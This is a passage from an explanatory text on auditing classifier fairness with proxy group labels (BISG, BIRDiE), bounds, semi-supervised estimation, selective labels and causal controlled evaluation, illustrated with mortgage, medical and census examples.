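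Weighting people by their probability of belonging to each group can miss a gap between the groups. Suppose 100 members of X and 100 members of Y live in one area, and a classifier selects 60% of X and 40% of Y. An evaluator who knows only the area would give everyone a 50% probability of belonging to each group. The weighted selection rate would then be 50% for both groups, although the true gap is 20 percentage points.

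### The error of the weighted estimate

Chen and colleagues derived a formula for this error, assuming that the group probabilities are correct. In the formula, D is 1 for people the classifier selects and 0 for others, G is 1 for group members and 0 for others, Z is the proxy information, and E means an average over the population.

1. In a large sample, the weighted selection rate approaches E[P(G = 1 given Z) × D]/P(G = 1).
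2. The true selection rate is E[G × D]/P(G = 1).
3. Among people with the same Z, the average of G × D equals the average of G times the average of D, plus the covariance of G and D. This is the definition of covariance.
4. Averaging over all values of Z and subtracting the true rate from the weighted one gives

weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(G, D given Z)]/P(G = 1).

In the evenly mixed area, the average of G × D for Group X is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and the product of the two averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance is 0.05, and dividing it by X's share of 0.5 gives an error of −10 points. For Y the error is +10 points.

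Testing more people does not reduce the error. The direction of the error depends on how people in different groups with the same proxy information fare. Weighting understates the gap if a disadvantaged group has lower selection rates than its neighbours in other groups, and overstates it if the group's rates are higher, for example because of affirmative action.

A more informative proxy does reduce it. If a share p of the people with the same proxy information belong to X, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap between X and Y among those people, so it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose each of the 200 people in the mixed area has one of two surnames. X includes 90 of the 100 people with the first surname and 10 of the 100 with the second. The classifier still selects 60% of X and 40% of Y, whatever their surname, so it selects 58 people with the first surname and 42 with the second.

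| Method | Selection rate, X | Selection rate, Y | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Weighting by area only | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Weighting by surname | 56.4% | 43.6% | 12.8 points |
| Thresholding by surname | 58% | 42% | 16 points |

Thresholding comes closer than weighting in this example, although it did far worse with the rich and poor neighbourhoods. It also understates the gap here, so thresholding does not always exaggerate gaps.

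Chen and colleagues point out that the weighted selection rate has no error if the proxy includes all the information the classifier uses. People with the same proxy information then all get the same decision, so the covariance is zero. This helps auditors who have the classifier's inputs and can estimate the probability of each group from them.

For error rates, the group probabilities must also be accurate among the people in the denominator. Suppose an area has 1,000 people from Group A and 1,000 from Group B, with the base rates and TPRs from the running example. Of the 300 truly positive people, 200 belong to A and 100 to B, but a proxy based only on area gives each person a 0.5 probability of being in either group, so the weighted count is 150 for each. The weighted TPR is 230/300, or 0.77, for both groups, although the true values are 0.80 for A and 0.70 for B.

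Wastvedt and colleagues extended the formula to the FNR, FPR, PPV and other rates. The error in a group's TPR depends on how far the proxy misstates the group's share of the positive people the classifier detected and of those it missed. In this example, B makes up 30% of the detected people and 43% of the missed ones, but the proxy puts both shares at 50%. Because the proxy overstates B's share more among detected people than among missed ones, B's TPR comes out too high. A proxy that also used the true outcome could correct B's share of the positive people, but it would still need to distinguish detected people from missed ones.

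### Seventeen million mortgage applications

Mortgages are an exception to the US restrictions on recording race, so researchers can use mortgage data to check proxies for race. Chen and colleagues estimated the race of each applicant in about 17 million applications from 2011 and 2012, using only the census tract because the public data contain no names. They then compared these estimates with the races that applicants had reported.

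Thresholding overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The formula explains why weighting understated the gaps. Weighting cannot detect a gap within a tract, and most people lived in tracts where white applicants had a higher approval rate than Black or Hispanic applicants.

Thresholding exaggerated the gap mainly because of which applicants it kept. Black applicants in mostly Black tracts had a lower approval rate than Black applicants elsewhere, and a high threshold counted only those in mostly Black tracts as Black. A threshold of 0.9 left 63% of all applicants unclassified, compared with 6.5% at 0.5. The exaggeration was smaller at 0.5, but Chen and colleagues warn against treating that threshold as the better choice. It was smaller because two opposite errors happened to offset each other more fully, which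 might not happen in other data.

The pattern did not hold for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who more often live in mixed areas and are economically closer to white applicants. For them, weighting understated the gap only slightly, and thresholding could overstate or understate it.

### Using surnames or decisions to recover the gap

In the surname example, the evaluator can recover the true gap by assuming instead that surname makes no difference to selection among members of the same group. Let x and y be the selection rates of the two groups. Then people with the first surname have a selection rate of 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.58, and those with the second have a rate of 0.1x + 0.9y = 0.42. The only solution is x = 0.60 and y = 0.40.

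McCartan and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to thousands of surnames at once in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*. Their method, BIRDiE, takes BISG probabilities as input and assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, place and other recorded characteristics. Unlike weighting, it allows race itself to affect the outcome.

*ℓBISG* (2026), which adapts BISG to places without census tables of race by surname, calls this assumption often more credible than the one behind weighting. This assumption is also better suited to audits, because weighting assumes no gap between racial groups among people with the same surname and address. But BIRDiE's assumption can also fail, for instance if a broad category such as "Asian" contains communities with different surnames and incomes. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity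 in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers what to do when place affects approval directly. One remedy is to use surnames alone, which avoids the problem but increases chance error.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues treat the decision as a clue to a person's race. In the mixed area, 60% of the people selected and 40% of those refused belong to X. If the evaluator gives everyone selected a 60% probability of belonging to X and everyone refused a 40% probability, the estimated selection rate for X is 60/(60 + 40), which is correct. The probabilities only have to match the group's true share, on average, among the people selected and among those refused, even if they are wrong for individuals.

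The evaluator needs some data on both race and decisions to learn these shares. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested one version of the method on 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states, and it estimated approval rates more accurately than weighting for all four racial groups. Weighting did especially badly for Black and Hispanic applicants. They tested a second version on about 200,000 voters in North Carolina. It estimated the racial make-up of each party almost perfectly, while BISG and two variants of it were consistently wrong in the same direction.

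These tests do not establish that a small amount of data on race is enough, although Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest it could be. In the mortgage study, the method was trained on 70% of the applications, or about a million people whose race was known. An evaluator with that many records could calculate the gap directly.

Even a modest random sample can be better than a proxy. In the surname example, the weighted estimate of the gap is off by 7.2 points no matter how many people the evaluator includes. A random sample with 93 people from each group who had stated their race would give an estimate with no statistical bias and a standard error of 7.2 points. The sample has to be random, however, and a voluntary question about race may not produce one, because people who answer may differ from those who do not.

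### Bounding the gap

Kallus and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions, proxies alone cannot determine the gap. The evaluator has one dataset with proxies and decisions and another with proxies and groups, but none that links groups to decisions, so many gaps are compatible with both datasets. Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest and largest gaps that fit the data.

In the surname example, the classifier selects 58 people with the first surname. Only 10 people with that surname belong to Y, so between 48 and 58 of those selected belong to X. Of the 42 people selected with the second surname, between 0 and 10 belong to X. The classifier therefore selects between 48 and 68 of X's 100 members, and the rest of the 100 people selected belong to Y. The gap could be anything from −4 to 36 points, so we cannot tell which group has the higher selection rate. If 98% of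 the people with each surname belonged to one group, the range would shrink to between 15 and 23 points.

These ranges account for uncertainty about group membership but not for sampling error, so a confidence interval has to be wider. Kallus and colleagues applied the method to mortgage lending and to the dosing of warfarin, a blood thinner. Stronger proxies and extra assumptions narrowed the ranges. A wide range is still useful because it shows that a precise-looking estimate from the same data depends on an assumption that can't be checked against those data.

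Other methods narrow the range by limiting how wrong the proxy can be. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) derives bounds that hold under certain conditions on covariances, which a developer can enforce while training a model. Wastvedt and colleagues have the evaluator choose a plausible range for the proxy's errors and then recompute each group's rate across that range.

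Wastvedt and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts osteoporosis, using Medicare records of 100,000 women. Some differences in false positive rate between racial groups remained even when they assumed large proxy errors, as long as those errors were unrelated to the model's mistakes. When they assumed that the two were perfectly correlated and that the proxy misstated group sizes by 20%, the ranges for all four groups overlapped. They consider that case unlikely, since they see no reason for having an unusual surname for one's race to be related to osteoporosis. Their simulations also suggest that in small groups, chance error usually matters more than the proxy's error.

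An outsider may have no individual records, only each group's size, base rate and selection rate. If a classifier had the same TPR and FPR in every group, each group's selection rate would equal FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR), so the selection rates would lie on a straight line when plotted against the base rates. In the running example, a TPR of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.08 in both groups would produce the same selection rates of 24% and 16%, so an outsider could not detect the real gap in TPR from these totals. If a third group had a base rate of 10% and a selection rate of 30%, it would fall off the line, and the outsider could conclude that the error rates differ between at least two of the groups.

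Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026) turn this reasoning into a general method in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*. They compute the smallest combination of error and unfairness that could have produced the published totals, where unfairness is the share of people whom the classifier treats differently from a common baseline. They warn that this lower bound can be very loose if almost everyone belongs to one of two groups.

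### LinkedIn's system

LinkedIn now uses weighting in its routine tests, as Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. About 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. The researchers first tried to correct the survey for self-selection, but got only the direction of gaps right, not the size, so they now combine the survey answers with BISG probabilities.

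The system also protects members' privacy. One team holds the race probabilities and another holds the results of the model under test. They exchange encrypted data, which lets the first team calculate weighted totals without seeing any member's results. Neither team sees a member's identity, race probabilities and results together. The software also replaces about 5% of the survey answers with random ones and blurs the most confident BISG probabilities to prevent anyone from identifying survey respondents.

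Osoba and colleagues report tests of two ranking systems. The first ranks members. The researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as one group, with everyone else and found no evidence that the system ranked either group too low in the top six positions. The second recommends items to members, and the quality of its rankings did not differ significantly among six racial and ethnic groups.

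These results are only weak evidence that the gaps are small. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' separate confidence intervals do not overlap, which misses some statistically significant gaps. Weighting also tends to hide gaps between members with similar surnames and addresses. In the second test, ranking quality for every group was less than 80% of the figure for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is most likely because they had to leave out members outside the US and in states with stricter privacy laws, so the people tested were not typical of the system's users.

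The paper also uses the name FPR for a different rate, a group's false positives divided by all its members instead of by its truly negative members. This rate depends on the base rate, so it is not comparable with the usual FPR.

### Filling in missing outcomes

When true outcomes are missing, the evaluator usually knows the classifier's score and decision for everyone but has checked the outcome for only a few people. Checking can be slow. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) reports that a doctor may need 2 to 15 minutes to label one medical image.

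Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) give an example in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* of how many labelled cases an evaluator may need without such help. The smaller group makes up 20% of the data, both groups have a base rate of 20%, and their TPRs are 95% and 90%. The evaluator needs at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of measuring the TPR gap to within one percentage point.

Both papers also use the unlabelled people, by estimating each one's probability of being truly positive. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 more members of Group B whose outcomes are unknown, and the classifier marks 320 of them positive. If the average probability of being truly positive is 43.75% among those 320 and 3.57% among the other 1,680, the classifier has found about 140 truly positive people and missed about 60. The estimated TPR is 140/200, or 0.70.

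The probabilities come from the labelled people, so the unlabelled data help only if the scores or other records are informative about the outcome. For example, the labelled sample may by chance contain unusually many patients with scores just below the threshold, who are more likely than other unflagged patients to be truly positive. The evaluator can correct for this imbalance because the unlabelled data show how common such scores are.

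Ji and colleagues convert scores into probabilities with a curve that has three adjustable numbers for each group. Their Bayesian model assumes that the groups' curves are similar, so the estimate for a group with few labels also uses information from the other groups. They prove that the average error in the estimated accuracy gap cannot exceed the sum of the two groups' calibration errors, and they found that unlabelled data consistently reduced the error across several standard datasets. But if no curve of the chosen shape fits the true relationship between scores and probabilities, the probabilities will be wrong however many labels the evaluator collects.

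Gao and Gronsbell designed their method, Infairness, to avoid this problem. It has three steps:

1. Within each group, use the labelled people to fit a regression that predicts the true outcome from the score, the classifier's yes-or-no decision and, if useful, other records such as age or type of insurance.
2. Use the regression to give every unlabelled person a probability of being truly positive.
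3. Calculate the TPR, FPR or another rate from these probabilities, as in the hospital example.

Including the decision in the regression protects the result from a wrong model. The fitting procedure makes the predicted number of positive people match the actual number in the labelled data, both among those the classifier marked positive and among those it marked negative. In the running example, the probabilities of the 32 people marked positive in Group B must add up to 14, and those of the other 168 must add up to 6. The TPR depends only on these two totals, so a regression can be wrong about individuals and still give the right TPR in large samples. A poor regression mainly makes the estimate less precise, because it wastes information.

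Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps by about half, compared with using labelled data alone, in audits of a model that detects depression from hospital records and a chest X-ray classifier. Doubling the number of labels would have a similar effect, and the reduction makes confidence intervals about 30% narrower. In the depression audit, 872 patients had expert labels and 28,766 did not. The variance of the estimated gaps in TPR and FPR between white and other patients fell by at least 43.5%, but neither gap was statistically significant with any of the methods tried.

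Gao and Gronsbell also compared Infairness with Ji and colleagues' method in simulations with 400 labelled people. Ji and colleagues' method was the most precise when its assumptions held. When the relationship between scores and outcomes also depended on another trait, it substantially understated the TPR gap, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, that share fell below 40%, because the intervals became narrower around the wrong value. The intervals from Infairness still contained the true gap close to 95% of the time.

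Infairness is therefore the safer choice for an audit, but it still requires labels in every group. In a simulation with about 40 labelled people in the smaller group, its intervals and those of the other methods were too narrow. Gao and Gronsbell developed the method for two groups and are still working on a version for many.

Infairness also requires the labelled people to be a random sample of everyone, or at least of each group. If doctors labelled only the patients who looked most ill, the regression would be based on unusual cases. When the chance of being labelled depends only on recorded information, the evaluator can correct for the uneven labelling by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are labelled less often.

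### Outcomes seen only for approved people

In some settings, the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees the work of only the people it hires. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels.

When labels are selective, outcomes are known only for accepted people. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a TPR gap calculated from these people alone is always zero, whatever the true gap. They were all accepted, so the TPR and FPR are both 100% in every group. The PPV is unaffected, because its denominator contains only accepted people.

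A lender could predict how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid, but errors in these predictions can create an apparent gap between groups. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 500 of whom would repay. In each group, the lender approves 400 of those 500 and 100 others, so the true TPR is 0.80 in both.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who repay | 400 | 400 |
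| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | 100 | 100 |
| Number predicted among rejected applicants | 100 | 200 |
| Apparent TPR | 400/500 = 0.80 | 400/600 = 0.67 |

The prediction is right for X but too high for Y, so the lender seems to overlook more of Y's good applicants. If the prediction for Y had been only 60, the apparent TPR would have been 400/460, or 0.87, and Y would have seemed better served than X. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion grows with a group's rejection rate and with the prediction error among its rejected applicants, an error the lender cannot observe.

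Without any predictions, we know only that between 0 and 500 of the rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, so each TPR could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.

Valdrighi and colleagues keep the predictions but estimate and bound their error among rejected applicants. They do this by reweighting the accepted applicants, whose real outcomes the lender can compare with its predictions. If the lender approves one in ten applicants with a certain financial history, each approved applicant can represent nine rejected ones with the same history. A lender that knew the error could correct its predicted number of good applicants and recover the true TPR. The reweighting gives the right error if two conditions hold. First, among applicants with the same recorded information, approval must be unrelated to whether they would repay. This condition fails if a loan officer relied on an impression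 from an interview. Second, every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. If the lender never approves people with a certain history, no accepted applicant can represent them, and if it very rarely does, the result depends on a handful of people.

Approving some applicants at random meets both conditions. If the lender gave loans to a random 50 of the 500 rejected members of a group and 10 repaid, it would estimate that about 100 of the 500 were good applicants, which gives a TPR of 0.80. The 95% interval would be roughly 0.72 to 0.90, much narrower than the range of 0.44 to 1. However, the lender expects to lose money on some of these loans, and in medicine or criminal justice a random decision may be unethical.

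### Outcomes recorded less accurately for one group

An outcome may be recorded for everyone and still be wrong more often in one group. Gao and Gronsbell recount a well-known case that Obermeyer and colleagues described in 2019. A commercial system used in US healthcare predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients who were equally ill, because they had less access to care, so the system selected too few of them for extra help. An evaluator who tested the system against recorded costs would have made the same mistake.

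Such errors distort a gap differently depending on whom they affect. Suppose Group X and Group Y each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill. In each group, a classifier marks 160 of the ill patients and 80 of the healthy ones positive, so the true TPR is 0.80 and the true FPR is 0.10. The records are accurate for X. The table shows what the evaluator would measure for Y with different kinds of error in Y's records.

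| Records for Group Y | Measured TPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 160/200 = 0.80 | 80/800 = 0.10 |
| Half of ill patients recorded as healthy, at random | 80/100 = 0.80 | 160/900 = 0.18 |
| 5% of healthy patients recorded as ill, at random | 164/240 = 0.68 | 76/760 = 0.10 |
| Half of the ill patients whom the classifier missed recorded as healthy | 160/180 = 0.89 | 80/820 = 0.10 |

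In the third row, mislabeling just 5% of healthy patients as ill produces a false TPR gap of 12 points, because healthy patients are so numerous that this adds 40 people to the 200 who are ill. The classifier correctly marks 36 of those 40 negative, but they are counted as missed cases. Mislabeling a random half of the ill patients as healthy leaves the TPR unchanged and inflates the FPR instead.

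The last row could arise if doctors order further tests mainly for patients the classifier marks positive. Some of the patients it misses never get a diagnosis, so they are missing from the denominator of the TPR. The classifier then seems to work better for Y than for X, although patients in Y are worse off.

If recording errors are unrelated to the classifier's decision among ill patients and among healthy ones, as in the second and third rows, the evaluator can correct the measured rates. The measured TPR is then an average of the true TPR and the true FPR, weighted by the shares of recorded positives who are really ill and healthy. In the third row, those shares are 200/240 and 40/240, so the measured TPR is 0.833 × 0.80 + 0.167 × 0.10 = 0.68. Everyone recorded as healthy in that row is healthy, so the measured FPR of 0.10 is correct, and solving the equation for the true TPR gives 0.80.

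To find the shares, the evaluator needs a reliable check, such as a second examination, for a random sample of each group. Sampling separately from the people the classifier marked positive and those it marked negative also shows whether the errors depend on its decision, as they do in the last row. If they do, the evaluator can estimate how many people in each set are really ill and compute the TPR and FPR from these estimates rather than from the original records.

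## Working out what a gap means

If an evaluator has plenty of data, and everyone's group and outcome are recorded correctly, chance and faulty records cannot explain a gap. People in one group may face different risks, the classifier may have poorer information about them, or its developer may have trained it on too few of them. These causes require different responses, but an evaluator cannot distinguish them using the TPR and FPR alone.

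### Accurate scores and unequal error rates

Imagine a hospital that decides which patients to test for a disease. Patients with a certain warning sign have a 40% risk of the disease and patients without it have a 10% risk, regardless of which of two groups they belong to. The hospital's score gives every patient the correct probability, so it is perfectly calibrated. Testing a patient is worthwhile when their risk is higher than the cost of the test divided by the benefit of early treatment. If the benefit is five times the cost, the threshold is 20%, and the hospital tests everyone with the sign.

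| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without the sign | 800, of whom 80 are ill | 500, of whom 50 are ill |
| Patients with the sign | 200, of whom 80 are ill | 500, of whom 200 are ill |
| TPR | 80/160 = 0.50 | 200/250 = 0.80 |
| FPR | 120/840 = 0.14 | 300/750 = 0.40 |
| PPV | 80/200 = 0.40 | 200/500 = 0.40 |

The hospital treats patients with the same risk alike, yet it misses half of the ill patients in X and a fifth of those in Y. To raise X's TPR to 0.80, it would have to test 480 patients in X who don't have the sign, and it would find 48 more cases. For each of those 480 patients, the test would cost twice its expected benefit.

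Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Whether a rule holds everyone to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but the TPR and FPR also average over people far from it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) concludes that gaps in error rates reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. *Fairness in machine learning*, a philosophical paper from 2020, argues that false positive rates do not matter in themselves, although they can matter indirectly.

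An expanded version of the first paper, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, applies the argument to diabetes screening. They estimated the diabetes risk of about 15,000 US adults from age, body mass index and race. With a single threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with FPRs of 79% and 67%. Equal screening rates would require thresholds of about 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Doctors would then skip some Asian Americans who would benefit from screening and screen some white Americans whose risk is too low to justify it. The researchers also prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the most beneficial policy gives the groups unequal selection rates and unequal FPRs.

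Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same case with the COMPAS data, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for a violent offence. A court that detained everyone with an estimated risk above 25% would have to change its threshold to 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants to equalise the FPRs with the smallest loss of utility. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its argument only works in this order.) The court would then detain some fairly low-risk white defendants and release some high-risk Black defendants, whose most likely victims live in their own communities.

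Closing the gap can make the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel replaced the scores of more and more Black defendants with group averages, which discards information. The FPRs became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The PPV has the same weakness. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. Each white applicant has either a 95% or a 50% chance, and each Black applicant has either a 99% or a 50% chance. Black borrowers then repay more often, so the bank appears to have held them to a higher standard, although it used the same one for everybody. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*,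 analyzed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem can produce misleading results in practice.

### Where the differences in risk come from

The inframarginality argument takes the estimated risks as given. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that differences in reoffending result from past social and economic discrimination, but deny that this makes an estimate of someone's present risk inaccurate. This is a good defence of the score but a weaker one of the decision, because a court that detains people for a risk that injustice helped to create adds to the burden on the group that suffered the injustice.

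The recorded outcome may also misrepresent one group, as healthcare costs did for Black patients. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same offence, a score that predicts arrests overstates the risk that Black defendants will commit crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent offences, which researchers believe are less prone to this error.

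Features are the recorded facts from which a classifier predicts, and poor ones cause a different problem. Suppose the patients of a third group, Z, are like those of Y, but their clinic does not record the warning sign. Of the 1,000 patients, 250 are ill, so a calibrated score gives every patient a 25% risk, and the hospital tests them all. Both the TPR and the FPR are 1.00, compared with 0.80 and 0.40 in Y. Y and Z have the same base rate, the same threshold and calibrated scores, but because of the missing feature, the 500 patients in Z without the warning sign, whose risk is 10%, have a test they would be better off without.

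A bank could deliberately deny loans to creditworthy Black people in poorer areas by basing its scores only on an applicant's neighbourhood and ignoring income and credit history. The scores could still be calibrated for Black and white applicants. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who give this example, compare it to the illegal practice of redlining.

Leaving group membership itself out of a score can have a similar effect. Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index. According to Corbett-Davies and colleagues, a threshold of 1.5% on a score that ignores race therefore works like a threshold of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients.

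A classifier can therefore have calibrated scores and unequal error rates whether the medicine is sound, as in X and Y, or patients are being neglected, as in Z. To tell which, the evaluator has to find out why the groups' scores are distributed differently.

### Causal graphs of group differences

Pfohl and colleagues set out the possible reasons for a gap as causal graphs, whose variables are the features, the true outcome and the group. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. They do not treat group membership as a direct cause of anything. A double-headed arrow between the group and another variable means that some unrecorded influence on that variable, such as exposure to pollution, varies between groups.

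In some problems, the features affect the outcome, as smoking affects the risk of lung disease. In others, the outcome affects the features, as an infection causes a cough. Each direction has two simple cases, and real data may combine them.

| Case | What differs between groups | What is the same | What explains a gap if the model ignores group | What explains a gap if the model uses group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
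| Covariate shift | How common each set of features is | The risk for people with the same features | Features or score | Features or score |
| Outcome shift | The risk for people with the same features | How common each set of features is | None of the three | Score |
| Label shift | The base rate | The features of positive people and of negative people | Outcome | Score |
| Presentation shift | The features of positive people, negative people or both | The base rate | None of the three | Score |

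The last two columns apply to the best possible model, which assigns each person the true probability of being positive given the model's inputs. A variable explains a gap if giving it the same distribution in every group would make the model perform equally well for all of them. Groups X and Y are an example of covariate shift because the sign indicates the same risk in both but is more common in Y.

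The best possible model is guaranteed to have equal TPRs and FPRs across groups only under label shift, and only if it ignores group membership. Suppose that in each of two groups, an infection leaves 80% of infected people with a cough, and 20% of uninfected people also have one. Half of one group is infected and a tenth of the other. A rule that classifies everyone with a cough as infected has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in both groups.

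A model that used group would assign people with a cough a risk of 80% in the first group and only 31% in the second. With a threshold of 50%, it would classify nobody in the second group as positive, so the TPRs would be 0.80 and zero. The model that ignored group had equal rates only because it treated people with very different risks alike.

When the best possible model uses group membership, a given score means the same risk in every group. Any remaining gap in performance comes from how the score distributions differ between groups, as in the inframarginality argument.

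### Controlled evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues propose a procedure called controlled evaluation to measure how much of a gap a chosen variable explains. It builds on a method that Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) describe in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* for models that perform worse when moved to a new place, such as from West Virginia to Maryland.

1. Choose a control variable: the features, the outcome or the score.
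2. Estimate each person's probability of belonging to the group of interest, given the control variable. Do this for the whole population, including the group's own members.
3. Weight everybody by that probability. The weighted population now has the same distribution of the control variable as the group.
4. Calculate the classifier's performance in the weighted population.
5. Subtract this from the group's ordinary performance, and use the bootstrap to put an interval around the result.

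If the difference is zero, the control variable explains the gap between the group and the population.

In the hospital example, the TPR is 280/410, or 0.68, for X and Y together and 0.50 for X alone, a gap of 18 points. X has 800 of the 1,300 patients without the warning sign, so each of those 1,300 gets a weight of 800/1,300, or 0.62. It has 200 of the 700 patients with the sign, so each of those 700 gets a weight of 200/700, or 0.29. The weighted population is then equivalent to 800 patients without the sign and 200 with it, the same mix as X. It has 80 ill patients of each kind, and its TPR is 0.50, the same as X's, so the sign explains the whole gap.

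Now suppose that X's patients without the sign have a 20% risk instead of 10%, perhaps because the disease often develops in X without producing the sign. The hospital does not know this and still tests only patients with the sign.

| | Ill without the sign | Ill with the sign | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 160 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 80/240 = 0.33 |
| Whole population | 210 of 1,300 | 280 of 700 | 280/490 = 0.57 |
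| Population weighted to match X | 129 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 80/209 = 0.38 |

X's gap from the population is 24 points before weighting and 5 points after. Most of the gap comes from how rarely X's patients have the sign, and the rest comes from the extra risk among those without it.

The remaining 5-point gap understates the problem, because most of the patients without the sign in the weighted population belong to X. If the evaluator weights only Group Y to match X, Y's TPR is 0.50, 17 points higher than X's. Pfohl and colleagues describe such direct comparisons but prefer to use the whole population because direct comparisons can be unstable. If very few people in Y resembled the typical member of X, those few would get enormous weights. Weights that are probabilities avoid this problem because they cannot exceed 1. Cai and colleagues avoid extreme weights by instead comparing the two populations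 only over the kinds of people that both contain.

The result also depends on which group is reweighted. Weighting X to match Y would leave a gap of 13 points instead of 17, because it would give more weight to patients with the sign, among whom the groups do not differ. A statement of how much of a gap the features explain is therefore incomplete without the population used as the standard.

### Simulations and census data

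Pfohl and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data. For each causal graph, they generated 50,000 people to train a model and 20,000 to test it. Everyone had a single numerical feature. Most of the results matched the theory:

- Controlling for the feature removed the difference in average prediction error under covariate shift, but not under outcome, label or presentation shift.
- Controlling for the outcome worked only under label shift, and only if the model ignored group.
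- Controlling for the score worked whenever a given score meant the same risk in both groups.

Giving the model access to group membership generally improved its predictions, except under covariate shift, where group membership adds no information once the features are known. Even when predictions improved, sensitivity often rose while specificity fell, or the reverse, so an evaluator who looked at only one of them could have mistaken the better model for the worse one.

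These simulations check the theory under ideal conditions. The researchers knew the causal graph and had far more data per feature than most evaluators have. They also computed their intervals as if the weights were fixed, which leaves out the uncertainty in estimating them.

They then used California census records for 2013 to 2018, where nobody knows the causal graph. In one task, a model predicted whether each of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who earned that much ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. In the other task, a model predicted whether each of about 729,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

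Controlling for features explained more of the performance differences in predicting income than in predicting public insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the features improved predictions only slightly for income, but improved them for nearly every group for insurance. Both findings suggest that income is closer to covariate shift. People of different races with the same age, education, occupation and working hours had fairly similar chances of a high income, whereas people with the same recorded features had less similar chances of public insurance. The data lacked something that affects insurance and varies between racial groups.

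The scores showed the same contrast. In models that ignored race, a given score corresponded to a somewhat different chance of having public insurance in nearly every group. For income, this happened only in a small category that combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Training a separate model for each group corrected the income scores for that category, but adding race to a single model did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the single model may have fitted these 8,910 people poorly because there were so few of them.

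### How a bad classifier can pass

Controlled evaluation can fully explain a gap even when the classifier is useless. Suppose the original hospital gets its rule backwards and tests only patients without the warning sign. Its TPR is then 0.50 in Group X and 0.20 in Group Y. If the evaluator weights the population to match Y, the weighted TPR is also 0.20, so the sign explains the whole gap. The calculation is correct because the hospital applies the same rule to patients with the same features, but that rule is bad for all of them. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that under covariate shift, an arbitrarily poor model that ignores group passes this evaluation, as the best model does.

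Controlling for the score has a similar weakness. Everyone in Group Z has a score of 0.25, and a quarter of them are ill, so the score explains the gap between Z and the rest of the population even though the clinic failed to record the warning sign.

The method also fails when the features reveal the group. Members of the group then have weights close to 1 and everyone else has weights close to 0, so the evaluator is comparing the group with itself and will find no difference. In one of the simulations, a higher value of the feature meant a higher risk in one group and a lower risk in the other. Controlling for the feature still removed the gap, because the groups' feature values hardly overlapped. An evaluator should look at the weights before trusting such a result, especially with detailed records or medical images.

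Choosing the control variable also means making a causal assumption. In the infection example, the rule based on coughing has a PPV of 80% in one group and 31% in the other. Controlling for the cough leaves this gap in place, because a cough indicates a different risk in each group. Controlling for the outcome removes it, because infected people cough equally often in both groups, as do uninfected people. Both calculations are correct. The second is more informative here, but only because infections cause coughs. Evaluators can test some assumptions, for example by checking whether group still predicts the outcome among people with the same features, but they cannot use such a test to identify the unrecorded causes of a difference.

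The data must also represent the population. If outcomes are known only for accepted applicants, for example, the evaluator sees a selected sample. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible model for the sample is also the best possible for the population if the model uses both the features and the group, and selection depended on nothing else. If selection depended on the outcome and on either the features or the group, the same score can correspond to different risks in different groups of the population, and a test on the selected data cannot detect this.

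### Controlling away a difference that matters

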